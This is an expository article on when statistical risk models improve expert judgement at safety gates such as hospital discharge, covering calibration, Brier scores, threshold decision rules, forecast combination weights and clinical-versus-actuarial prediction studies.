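# Do Statistical Models Add to Expert Judgement in High-Stakes Safety Decisions?

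## What it means for a model to add to an expert's judgement

A safety gate is a go or no-go decision before a launch, a hospital discharge, an industrial operation or the release of an AI system. Experts usually make it, using their training, experience and whatever they can find out about the case. Often they also have a risk model, which is an explicit formula or procedure that calculates the probability or expected size of harm from stated inputs. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since at least the 1950s, and many professions now use both together. Even a good formula may add nothing to what a competent expert would have decided without it, and we need a few definitions to tell when it does add something.

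An emergency doctor whose patient has vomited blood can admit the patient or send them home with an appointment. One aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for eight findings: blood urea, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, black stools, fainting, liver disease and heart failure. A pulse of 100 or more adds one point, a haemoglobin below 10 grams per decilitre adds six, and the total runs from 0 to 23. Laine, Barkun and colleagues (2021) suggest in the American College of Gastroenterology's *ACG Clinical Guideline* that patients who score 0 or 1 be sent home. The outcome that matters is whether the patient later needs a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or dies.

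Here the doctor is the expert. The score becomes a risk model once someone matches each total to the share of past patients with that total who came to harm. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm typically has only the structured data in the health record, while a doctor can examine the patient. Two patients with the same inputs get the same score, even if one looks far sicker than the other.

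### Better than the expert, or better with the expert?

Suppose that over 1,000 such patients, the doctors alone decide wrongly 100 times, the score alone 60 times, and doctors who have looked at the score 80 times. (The figures are invented.) The model is more accurate than the expert, by 40 errors. Doctors who have looked at the score make 20 fewer errors than doctors alone. This is augmentation, which means that expert and model together beat the expert alone. Synergy means that they beat both the expert alone and the model alone, and this hospital does not have it because the score alone makes 20 fewer errors than doctors who have looked at it.

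*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where the combination outperforms the human alone, from synergy, where it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. The paper also explains why people confuse the two. Many evaluations measure augmentation, but most people who talk about the promise of combining humans with machines mean synergy, since otherwise one would simply use whichever of the two was better. Augmentation is still a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to the machine. This applies to many safety gates, because a named person has to sign.

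If the doctors alone still make 100 errors, but the score alone makes 130 and the two together make 85, the model loses the head-to-head comparison, yet the pair shows both augmentation and synergy. These two tests differ only when the model is better than the expert. A weaker source can help a stronger one if it tends to go wrong on different patients, so the benefit of combining them depends heavily on the error correlation, the degree to which the two are wrong in the same direction on the same cases. The head-to-head comparison measures the replacement advantage, which is how much lower one source's error is than the other's when each is used alone. Someone who already has an expert and is deciding whether to add a model needs the combination value, which is how much the best mixture of the two reduces error compared with the source already in use.

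"Expert plus model" can mean two things. A statistician can combine the doctor's estimate and the model's score using a formula, with weights chosen to minimise error, or the doctor can look at the score and then decide. Testing the formula shows how much there is to gain from having both, while testing the doctor's decisions shows how much of that gain is achieved in practice. Doctors may even make worse decisions with the score than without it, if they ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

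### Where the model's numbers come from

A fitted model has parameters estimated from recorded outcomes. The points in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, for example, are based on a regression on more than 1,700 hospital admissions in Scotland. An elicited model can look the same, but experts supply its parameters. Engineers might judge that a valve and its backup each fail to open once in 100 demands, and the model multiplies the two rates to get one double failure in 10,000.

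Some models fall between expert judgement and statistical derivation. The HEART score for chest pain gives 0 to 2 points for each of five items, and according to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, a review of such tools, its designers used no formal statistical derivation. Heart attacks and similar events are common enough among people who arrive with chest pain that hospitals could still check the score against outcomes afterwards.

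Many gates do not meet that last condition. Bleeding patients supply plenty of bad outcomes to learn from. Stanley, Laine and colleagues (2017) followed 3,012 of them at six hospitals in *Comparison of risk scoring systems for patients presenting with upper gastrointestinal bleeding*, and 45% needed an intervention or died. But if an operation fails once in 1,000 attempts and only 200 attempts are on record, the chance that the record contains no failures is 0.999 to the power 200, or about 82%. A regression finds weights by comparing the cases that failed with those that did not, so here it would most likely have no failures to compare.

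A record without failures also has to be long to show that failures are rare. Laine and colleagues cite a hospital that discharged 103 patients with scores of 0 or 1, none of whom needed hospital treatment or died within 30 days. That is reassuring, but if the true rate of harm were 2.9%, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no cases among 103 patients. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 discharges without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

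An elicited model can be used where failure data are scarce, since experts can put a number on an event that has never happened. But the model may repeat what its makers already believed. If the same experts supply the inputs and later make the safety decision, their agreement with the output confirms very little. A record too sparse to fit a model is also too sparse to check one. The model can still help with arithmetic, because experts may know the parts of a system better than they know the whole, and few people combine probabilities reliably in their heads. But the result depends on the inputs. If a valve and its backup each fail once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. If some shared cause makes the backup fail one time in ten when the first valve has failed, both fail together once in 1,000 demands, and that one-in-ten figure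 may never have been measured.

### Scoring a forecast

So far, "error" has meant a wrong decision. But forecasts are probabilities, and a probability can be good or bad in more than one way.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a doctor estimates a 5% risk of harm for each of 200 patients, about 10 of them should come to harm. If 20 do, the observed rate is 10%, and anyone who relies on the doctor's estimate will run twice the risk they expect.

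Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that end in harm than to cases that do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in harm received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Patient | Forecast | Harm? | Squared difference |
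|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | yes | 0.4900 |
| B | 8% | yes | 0.8464 |
| C | 10% | no | 0.0100 |
| D | 5% | no | 0.0025 |
| E | 2% | no | 0.0004 |

A harmed patient can be paired with an unharmed one in six ways. The harmed patient has the higher forecast in five of them (all but B against C), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. For comparison, Stanley and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.86 for the Glasgow-Blatchford score as a predictor of intervention or death.

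Good discrimination does not imply good calibration, or vice versa. Halving all five forecasts would leave the AUC at 0.83 but worsen their already poor calibration. Assigning every patient the average risk would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, but they would no longer separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0, and lower is better. The last column of the table adds up to 1.35, and dividing by five gives 0.27. If the forecaster had said 40% for everyone, the share who did come to harm, the score would have been 0.24. The constant forecast scores better, even though it ranks nobody, because the original forecasts averaged 11% in a group where 40% were harmed. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility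 of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) shows the same effect on a larger scale with four versions of one hypothetical model, all with an AUC of 0.75. The Brier score is 0.139 for the well-calibrated version and 0.176 for the one that understates risk the most.

When harm is rare, the Brier score barely separates forecasts that differ in important ways. Suppose harm follows in one case out of 100. A forecaster who says harm is impossible every time scores 0.0100, and one who says 1% every time scores 0.0099. The scores differ by only 0.0001, although the difference between the forecasts would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to go ahead.

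### The gate rule

To see which differences matter at a gate, put values on the outcomes. Count not going ahead as zero. Going ahead gains B if all is well and loses L if harm follows. With a probability of harm p, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p)B − pL.

This is above zero when B is greater than p(B + L), which gives the rule: go ahead only if

p < B/(B + L).

If harm is 99 times as bad as a safe outcome is good, L = 99B and the limit is B/(100B), or 1%. If it is 19 times as bad, the limit is 5%.

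Medicine has used this algebra for decades. Pauker and Kassirer set it out for treatment decisions in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and included a second threshold for when to run another test before deciding, which is also an option at many gates. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The formula is the same, though the letters stand for different things. They also warn that it breaks down if the probability and the values are not independent, because the same outcome is then counted twice. The equivalent mistake at a gate would be to lower L because harm seems unlikely, which p already accounts for.

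The limit depends on the case as well as on the kind of decision. Laine and colleagues tell doctors to consider a patient's social support and access to care after discharge. A bleed that restarts is more dangerous for someone who lives alone and far from a hospital, so L is larger and the limit lower, even if the chance of a bleed is the same. No risk model supplies the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes as typically subjective and which varies between clinicians and between patients.

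The limit also needs a definition of harm. Stanley and colleagues recorded 564 patients with scores of 0 or 1, of whom 3.4% needed an intervention or died, and 0.4% died. Under a limit of 1%, these patients would be admitted if harm includes needing an intervention, but discharged if it means only death. Setting L separately for each harm resolves this conflict. A transfusion that comes a day late is far less bad than a death, so its limit should be much higher.

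In their guideline, Laine and colleagues ask for a false-negative rate of at most 1%, meaning that of every 100 patients who will need treatment or die, no more than one has a low score (0 or 1). This is easy to mistake for the risk among patients sent home, which is the figure required for the gate rule. In their example of 250 patients, 100 will come to harm, and one of them has a low score. Of the other 150, 50 have low scores. One of the 51 low scorers therefore comes to harm, a risk of about 2% among those sent home. The guideline nevertheless concludes by describing such patients as having a risk of 1% or less.

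### Better forecasts, same decision

With the limit still at 1%, suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 5% and a model lowers the estimate to 3%. The patient stays in hospital because both numbers are above the limit. If the doctor puts a second patient's risk at 1.5% and the model lowers the estimate to 0.5%, the change is smaller but it reverses the decision.

A model can improve forecasts without improving decisions, and the Brier score ranks the two moves in the opposite order from their value to the decision. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so a better forecast can reduce only the squared gap. Suppose the model is right both times. The move from 5% to 3% then lowers the expected score by 0.0004, four times the 0.0001 reduction from moving 1.5% to 0.5%, but it doesn't change the decision. The move to 0.5% changes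 a refusal, worth zero, into a discharge with an expected value of 0.995B − 0.005 × 99B, or half of B.

The model can also change a decision for the worse. If the second patient's true risk was 1.5%, the model led the doctor to choose a discharge with an expected value of minus half of B.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an introductory chapter on probability for clinicians, applies the same standard to medical tests, calling a test useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. Its example is a man with typical angina, whose history alone makes coronary artery disease 90% likely. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment even at 76%, so the test wouldn't change the plan, although it is informative.

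A test with a better Brier score can lead to worse decisions. Assel and colleagues imagine a dangerous condition that 20% of patients have and that a mild treatment cures, with a missed case 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. One test catches half of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. Another catches 95% of the cases and wrongly flags half of the healthy patients. Per 1,000 patients, the first test misses 100 cases and causes 40 needless treatments, while the second misses 10 and causes 400. If each test result is treated as a forecast of 0 or 1, the Brier score is the share of errors, which is 0.14 for the first test and 0.41 for the second (lower is better). But when each miss is weighted by 19, the first test does as much harm as 1,940 needless treatments, and the second as much as 590.

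## Theory: when a second forecast improves the first

A second forecast can bring an estimate closer to the truth even if it does not change a decision, and statisticians have worked out when it does so on average. Much of the theory comes from economics and business, where people forecast quantities such as sales and later learn the actual figures, but the algebra also applies to probabilities of harm.

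Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, noticed that people with two forecasts of the same event usually try to find out which is better and discard the other. They thought this unwise if the aim is accuracy, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each set according to its past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

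### The best mixture of two forecasts

Suppose a site manager may lift a heavy load by crane only if the wind stays below a certain speed. A meteorologist (the expert) and a statistical model each forecast the peak wind in knots. Both forecasts are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero. The expert's errors have a standard deviation of 3 knots and the model's 2 knots (both figures are invented). For an unbiased forecast, the mean squared error equals the variance of the errors, so it is 9 for the expert and 4 for the model.

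Give the expert's forecast a weight of w and the model's a weight of 1 − w. The error of the mixture is then the same mixture of the two errors. If a and b are the standard deviations of the expert's and the model's errors, and r is the error correlation, the variance of the mixture is

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab.

This is a U-shaped curve in w. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight for the expert,

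w* = (b² − rab)/(a² + b² − 2rab),

and putting that weight back into the first formula gives the lowest variance that any mixture can reach,

a²b²(1 − r²)/(a² + b² − 2rab).

With a = 3 and b = 2, the best weight is (4 − 6r)/(13 − 12r) and the lowest variance is 36(1 − r²)/(13 − 12r). The table compares this with a plain average, which gives each forecast a weight of one half.

| Error correlation | Expert's best weight | Variance of best mixture | Variance of plain average |
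|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.38 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 3.81 | 5.65 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the expert's best weight is almost a third, despite the expert being much less accurate, and the mixture has a variance of 2.77, compared with 4 for the model alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the mixture's variance is 3.86, less than 4% better than the model's. At a correlation of two thirds, which is the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the expert's, the expert's best weight is zero and the mixture is no better than the model alone.

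When the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is above two thirds, the best weight on the expert's forecast is negative. At a correlation of 0.8, if the expert's forecast is higher than the model's, the model's forecast tends to be too high as well, so the best estimate is below both. If the model forecasts 20 knots and the expert 24, the best estimate is about 19.

When the expert's weight is negative, the combined estimate falls as hers rises. Few site managers would lower their estimate for that reason, and they would have good reason to hesitate, because a negative weight helps only if the correlation is estimated well and doesn't change. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the expert a weight of −0.64 and the combined forecast a variance of 3.11. If the correlation in the next set of cases is 0.5, the same weights produce a variance of 8.1, about twice that of the model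 alone.

The plain average has a variance of 4.75 at a correlation of 0.5, which is worse than the model alone. It still beats the expert at every correlation, because its variance never exceeds 6.25, and the expert's is 9. Averaging therefore always achieves augmentation in this example, but it achieves synergy only when the correlation is below 0.25, where the average also beats the model.

### Does the information have to differ?

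Combining two sources helps only if their errors differ. The common claim that the sources need different information is roughly right, but different information is neither necessary nor sufficient for different errors.

Averaging two judges' forecasts can reduce error even when both judges see exactly the same facts. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) treat an expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available cues plus random noise, which represents errors in reading or combining the cues. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from the limits of the shared facts and 1 from the judge's own noise. Averaging the two forecasts halves the variance from noise and leaves the shared part unchanged, so the total falls to 3.5. Averaging a hundred such judges would lower it to 3.01, but no number of judges could bring it below 3.

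If both judges used the same facts perfectly, their forecasts would be identical and averaging them would change nothing. If only one judge used the facts perfectly, that judge's forecast would have the lowest mean squared error possible from those facts. Mixing in the other forecast could not improve it, because the mixture would also be a forecast made from those facts. Combining forecasts therefore helps only if their errors differ, but that difference is not enough. Bates and Granger noted that one forecast may use variables the other leaves out, or may assume a different relationship between the same variables, and warned that the second kind of difference need not lead to a better combination.

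Sources with different information can also fail to help each other, for instance when their cues are correlated. Suppose two judges each use a different cue, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.8. Under Broomell and Budescu's model, the judges' opinions will also have a correlation of 0.8, apart from any noise, even though the judges share no cue. Two inspectors who read different gauges on the same pipe are an example.

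One forecaster may also have all of the other's information and more. Suppose the wind model makes perfect use of everything the expert uses and of some further measurements. The expert's error is then the model's error plus a separate error from lacking those measurements. The variances add up as 9 = 4 + 5, and the covariance between the expert's and model's errors is 4, the variance of the part they share. Their correlation is therefore 4/(3 × 2), or two thirds. This is the point in the table where the expert's weight reaches zero, because the model already uses all of the expert's information.

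### How much a second source is worth

The Brier score is also a mean squared error, so a similar derivation works for probabilities. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) uses that derivation to separate the replacement advantage from the combination value.

Let g be the forecast already in use, f the new one, and y the outcome. The existing error is e = g − y, and the disagreement between the forecasts is d = f − g. Moving the existing forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the new one gives g + λd, with an error of e + λd. Its expected Brier score is the mean of (e + λd)², which expands to

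(Brier score of g) + 2λC + λ²D,

where C is the mean of d × e and D is the mean of d². This is again a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at λ* = −C/D. The improvement there is C²/D, and this is the combination value.

Replacing the old forecast altogether means setting λ to 1, which changes the score by 2C + D. The replacement advantage is therefore −2C − D. Writing both quantities in terms of the best weight makes them easier to compare:

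combination value = D × λ*²

replacement advantage = D × (2λ* − 1).

The new source is more accurate on its own only if its best weight is above one half, but combining it with the first forecast can improve accuracy whenever that weight is not zero. The combination value equals the replacement advantage plus D × (1 − λ*)², so it is never smaller, and the two are equal only when it is best to switch to the new source completely.

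Four invented cases show a weaker source helping a stronger one.

| Case | Expert (g) | Model (f) | Outcome | d × e | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | harm | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | no harm | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | harm | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10% | 60% | no harm | +0.05 | 0.25 |

The expert's Brier score is 0.085 and the model's is 0.185, more than twice as bad. But C is −0.035 and D is 0.17, so the best weight for the model is about 0.2. Moving each of the expert's forecasts a fifth of the way towards the model's lowers the score to 0.078. This helps because the model does well on the two cases where the expert was unsure. The model does badly on cases 3 and 4, but the expert was nearly right on those, so a small move adds little to the error.

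In the crane example, with an error correlation of 0.5, nearly all of the gain comes from replacing the expert with the model. An employer who has only the expert would lower the variance from 9 to 4 by switching to the model, and to 3.86 by using the best mixture of the two. The combination value is 5.14, of which 5 is replacement advantage. A large combination value may simply mean that the new source is better, and it does not prove that the old one still contributes anything.

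A better score after mixing does not always mean that the new source contains information about individual cases. The doctor's forecasts for the five patients in section one were far too low on average, and mixing them with a constant forecast of 40% lowers their Brier score from 0.270 to 0.229. The constant improves the doctor's calibration, but recalibrating the doctor's own forecasts could have done the same. Tiwari and colleagues guard against this by recalibrating the existing forecast before they measure what a language model adds to it. They still find that language models improve forecasts that are more accurate than the models' own.

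Econometricians say that one forecast encompasses another if the other should get no weight when the two are combined. Chong and Hendry turned this idea into a test in 1986. In the notation above, g encompasses f when C is zero. Using past cases, an analyst can calculate how far each outcome lay above the existing forecast (y − g) and how far the new forecast lay above it (f − g), then regress y − g on f − g. The slope is an estimate of λ*. If it is clearly different from zero, the disagreements between the forecasts help predict the existing forecast's errors.

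One forecast can encompass another without being encompassed by it. At a correlation of two thirds, the wind model encompasses the expert, but the expert doesn't encompass the model, whose best weight is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, neither encompasses the other. If an analyst runs the regression on a short record with few failures, a slope near zero may only mean that there was too little data to detect a contribution.

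The result also depends on which cases the analyst pools. Suppose a model's best weight is 0.4 in one half of the cases and −0.4 in the other, and the average squared disagreement is 0.05 in each half. Over all the cases, the model's best weight is zero, so the existing forecast appears to encompass it. Using a separate weight for each half would improve the Brier score by 0.4² × 0.05, or 0.008. Tiwari and colleagues prove that, in general, the gain from separate weights is the average, over groups, of the squared disagreement multiplied by the squared distance between the group's best weight and the common one. The actual gain may be smaller, because each group's weight has to be estimated from only that group's share of the record.

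### Many experts with shared errors

A safety gate rarely depends on a single expert, and a review board may have ten members. How much a risk model can add to the members' opinions depends on how similar their errors are.

If J experts are equally accurate, with an error variance of s², and every pair has the same error correlation r, the variance of their average is

s²[1 + (J − 1)r]/J.

An average of n independent experts would have a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the board is equivalent:

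n = J/[1 + (J − 1)r].

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper bounds on precision as remarkably low. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. As more experts are added, the equivalent number approaches 1/r, where r is the error correlation, so it can't exceed 2 at a correlation of 0.5 or 1.25 at a correlation of 0.8.

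A correlation of 0.5 can easily arise. Suppose each of the ten experts has studied 100 test results, 50 seen by all ten and 50 seen by no one else, and reports their average. The experts' errors then have a correlation of 0.5. Together they have seen 550 results, but the average of their reports is only as precise as an average of 182, because it counts each shared result ten times. This limit applies to combining opinions, so a board can partly avoid it by pooling the raw results, which would let it use all 550.

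Broomell and Budescu collect several measurements of how closely experts agree. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine saw the same five pieces of information and forecast how many pages of advertising the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The formula requires the correlation between errors, so these figures can't be put straight into it where they describe opinions. Two excellent doctors' opinions, for example, could have a correlation of 0.9 because both are right about most patients, even if their few errors were unrelated.

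The formula also shows what kind of source to add. If each expert's errors have a standard deviation of 3 and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten experts has an error variance of 4.95. An eleventh expert of the same kind lowers it to 4.91. A model that is no more accurate than one of the experts, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, lowers it to 3.19 if it is given the weight that minimises the variance. According to Broomell and Budescu, Hogarth similarly concluded in 1978 that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than simply adding the most accurate individuals. A model whose inputs are elicited from the same ten experts is likely to add little, as the eleventh expert does, unless its arithmetic corrects mistakes that they all make.

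### When nobody knows how good the model is

All these formulas assume that the team knows the variances and correlations. A team with a new model can run it on hundreds of cases and see how often it agrees with the experts, but may have to wait years to learn how often it is correct. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what the team can safely do in the meantime.

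They imagine a decision-maker who has her own forecast, h, and an AI system's forecast, m, of an unknown quantity θ. She knows how accurate she is, how much m varies and how closely m follows h, but she knows only a range for how closely m follows θ. She wants a rule for using m that is never worse on average than relying on h alone, and is sometimes better, wherever in that range the true value lies.

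If she did know the relationship, she could reduce her error by giving m some weight whenever m contained information about θ that she could not get from h. That weight could be negative, as it was for the wind expert. When she doesn't know the relationship, she may not know whether the weight should be positive or negative, and then any nonzero weight could increase her error.

The exact condition for a positive weight that is guaranteed to help is

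γ < δ × Var(h | θ)/Var(h).

Here δ is the smallest possible covariance between m and the truth, and γ is the largest possible covariance between the human's errors and the AI's errors. The fraction is the share of the variance in the human's forecast that is noise. The formula assumes that h is on the right scale, so that the best estimate of θ based on h alone is h itself. The covariance between the errors must be smaller than the AI's minimum covariance with the truth multiplied by that share. The more the errors overlap, the more closely the AI's forecast must track the truth, or the noisier the human's forecast must be, for the AI to help.

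If the condition holds, the reduction in mean squared error that she can guarantee is the square of the gap between its two sides, divided by the variance of m. Suppose θ and m both have a variance of 1, the expert's forecast accounts for 60% of the variance in θ, and the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.3. The expert alone has a mean squared error of 0.4, and 40% of the variance in her forecasts is noise, so the condition requires γ to be below 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If γ is zero, the guaranteed improvement is 0.12², which is 3.6% of the expert's error. The improvement falls to 0.1% if γ is 0.1 and rises to 12% if γ is −0.1.

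When the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is at most zero, so any positive δ meets the condition. The decision-maker then needs to believe only that the AI is at least slightly related to the truth. A model can follow her forecast closely because both follow the truth or because both make the same mistakes, and the lack of positive correlation between their errors rules out the second reason.

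Byun and Wilder's algebra also shows that the condition holds exactly when the smallest covariance m might have with the truth is larger than its covariance with the expert's forecast, which is easy to measure. In the example, suppose m's covariance with the expert's forecast is 0.4, while its covariance with the truth could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.3 the model mostly repeats the expert's mistakes and should have a negative weight, and at 0.6 it should have a positive one. The model contains new information in both cases, but the decision-maker cannot use it without risking a worse forecast.

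A guarantee over the whole range of possible relationships is a demanding standard. Someone willing to put probabilities on those relationships can average over them and use the model if it is likely to help, accepting that it may hurt. Many economic forecasters would accept that risk. A board that has to answer for each accident might prefer the guarantee, although relying on the expert alone also has risks.

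The result also applies to go or no-go decisions, which Byun and Wilder model as investing in a project if its chance of success is high enough. Their rule uses the two forecasts to calculate a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of that chance. It approves the project if even the pessimistic estimate is high enough, rejects it if even the optimistic one is too low, and otherwise keeps the human's decision. As the errors become more positively correlated, the rule can safely intervene in fewer cases, and eventually it always keeps the human's decision.

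Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors on real forecasts, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI language models from 2025. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about time series and prediction markets with 7,383 human forecasts. It was 0.216 on 43 social-science survey experiments, where people and language models had predicted the size of each effect. Both correlations are positive, which makes it harder for a second forecast to improve the first.

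The first correlation may be unreliable. The human forecasts on ForecastBench had a mean squared error of 0.514 before recalibration, about twice the 0.25 that a forecaster would score by always saying 50%. Errors that large suggest something unusual about the data or the scale, which could also have inflated the correlation. The survey experiments are the more credible example, and their correlation is much weaker.

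They also tried to change the correlation by prompting, such as by telling the language model to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious answer. The correlation turned negative for only one combination of prompt and dataset, the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, where it fell from 0.216 to −0.338. That prompt made the language model less accurate, raising its mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it reduced the error of the mixture of human and AI forecasts from 0.00510 to 0.00490. The recalibrated human forecasts alone had an error of 0.00524. The gain is small because the human forecasts were far more accurate than the model's to begin with.

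### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Many forecasters take a plain average even though the best weights seem easy to derive, and the average often does as well or better. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) describes the consensus forecasts that Robert Eggert had published since 1976 as generally regarded as among the most accurate forecasts of the economy. Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of national output from four large econometric models. They used the simple average as their benchmark and noted that it had beaten some more complicated schemes. This seems to conflict with the crane example, where the plain average was clearly worse.

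In the crane example, the variances and the correlation were given, but in practice people estimate them from past errors, and the estimates are somewhat wrong. Using a weight w instead of the best weight w* raises the variance of the mixture by D × (w − w*)², where D is now the variance of the difference between the two errors. At a correlation of 0.5, D is 7 and the expert's best weight is one seventh. Using one half instead raises the variance by 0.89, from 3.86 to 4.75.

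Estimated weights have a cost too. If the errors are normally distributed and the process doesn't change, estimating the weights of k sources from n past cases multiplies the lowest possible variance, on average, by

1 + (k − 1)/(n − k).

For the expert and the wind model, estimating the weights from n past cases adds 3.86/(n − 2) to the variance. With seven or more cases, this is less than the 0.89 that the plain average adds, so the estimated weights do better. If the expert's standard deviation were 2.2 instead of 3, her best weight would be 0.41 and the plain average would add only 0.04. Estimated weights would then need about 85 past cases to do as well as the plain average.

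Estimating weights from past cases adds more error when there are more sources. For ten equally accurate experts, the best weights are one tenth each, and the plain average uses those weights without needing any data. Estimating the weights from 20 past cases multiplies the variance by 1.9, from 4.95 to 9.4, which is slightly worse than the variance of 9 from picking one expert at random. With 100 past cases, the variance is still about 5.4.

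Simple averages tend to beat estimated weights when the sources are about equally accurate, the record is short and there are many weights to estimate. They also have an advantage when conditions change, because estimated weights can be extreme. In the crane example, a weight of −0.64 doubled the variance once the correlation shifted. A plain average is therefore a good choice for a panel of similar experts but a poor one for a gate with one expert and one much better model.

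Several methods lie between the two extremes. One ignores correlations and weights each source by the inverse of its error variance. In the crane example, this gives the expert a weight of 4/13. If the correlation is 0.5, the combined forecast has a variance of 4.05, which is much better than the plain average but slightly worse than the model alone. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) describe another method in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, which estimates each expert's variance separately but assumes the same correlation for every pair. With ten experts, this requires 11 estimates instead of 55.

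A more flexible approach, shrinkage, pulls the estimated weights towards a safe starting point and lets them move away as evidence builds up. Tiwari and colleagues fit one set of weights to all past questions and another to each category of question. The category's weights count for n/(n + 50) of the final weights, where n is the number of resolved questions in that category. With 10 questions they count for one sixth, and with 50 they count for half.

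Su and colleagues use shrinkage differently, penalising departures from prior weights, which may reflect past accuracy. A second term reduces the weight of any forecast that lies far from the others on the case at hand. The method beat its benchmarks on Walmart sales data and on a long-running survey of economic forecasters. The proof shows that its error falls at the same rate as the simple average's as the number of experts grows. The extra flexibility therefore does no harm in large panels, but the evidence that it helps comes from the two datasets.

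That second term could be a problem at a safety gate, where the one engineer who disagrees may have seen something the others missed. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an outlying forecast may reflect valuable private information, and they rely on past performance to protect experts who make such forecasts. With only one expert and one model, both are equally far from the midpoint, so the term cannot single out either and only pulls the weights towards one half.

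All these methods need some record of outcomes before they can improve on their starting point. Tiwari and colleagues' method returns the existing forecast unchanged until at least 150 questions have been resolved. A gate decided five times a year would take 30 years to reach that number.

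## Head-to-head comparisons of experts and statistical models

Researchers usually compare an expert with a formula by having both predict the outcomes of the same cases. They score each set of predictions against what happened, without combining the two. The difference between the scores is the replacement advantage. Well over a hundred of these head-to-head comparisons have been published for predictions about health and human behaviour.

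One of the first comparisons of experts and statistical models concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner one point for every favourable factor on a list of 21, such as having held a job. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would violate parole, one psychiatrist was right 30% of the time and another 51%. Burgess's count was also right 51% of the time, and it classified every man, while the psychiatrists left some as uncertain. Those were probably the hardest cases, so the psychiatrists' percentages would likely have been lower if they had classified everyone.

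The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction clinical if a person made it informally, and statistical if it came from a formula or table based on past cases. The statistical method did at least as well in every comparison, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). In one study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades after interviewing each student and seeing their test scores, school records, a personality inventory and an eight-page form. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

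### Counting wins, ties and losses

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies of outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to job success and bankruptcy. Each study compared clinical and mechanical predictions for the same cases. A mechanical prediction comes from any fixed procedure that always gives the same answer from the same inputs. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and in none did the formula use more information than the clinicians had.

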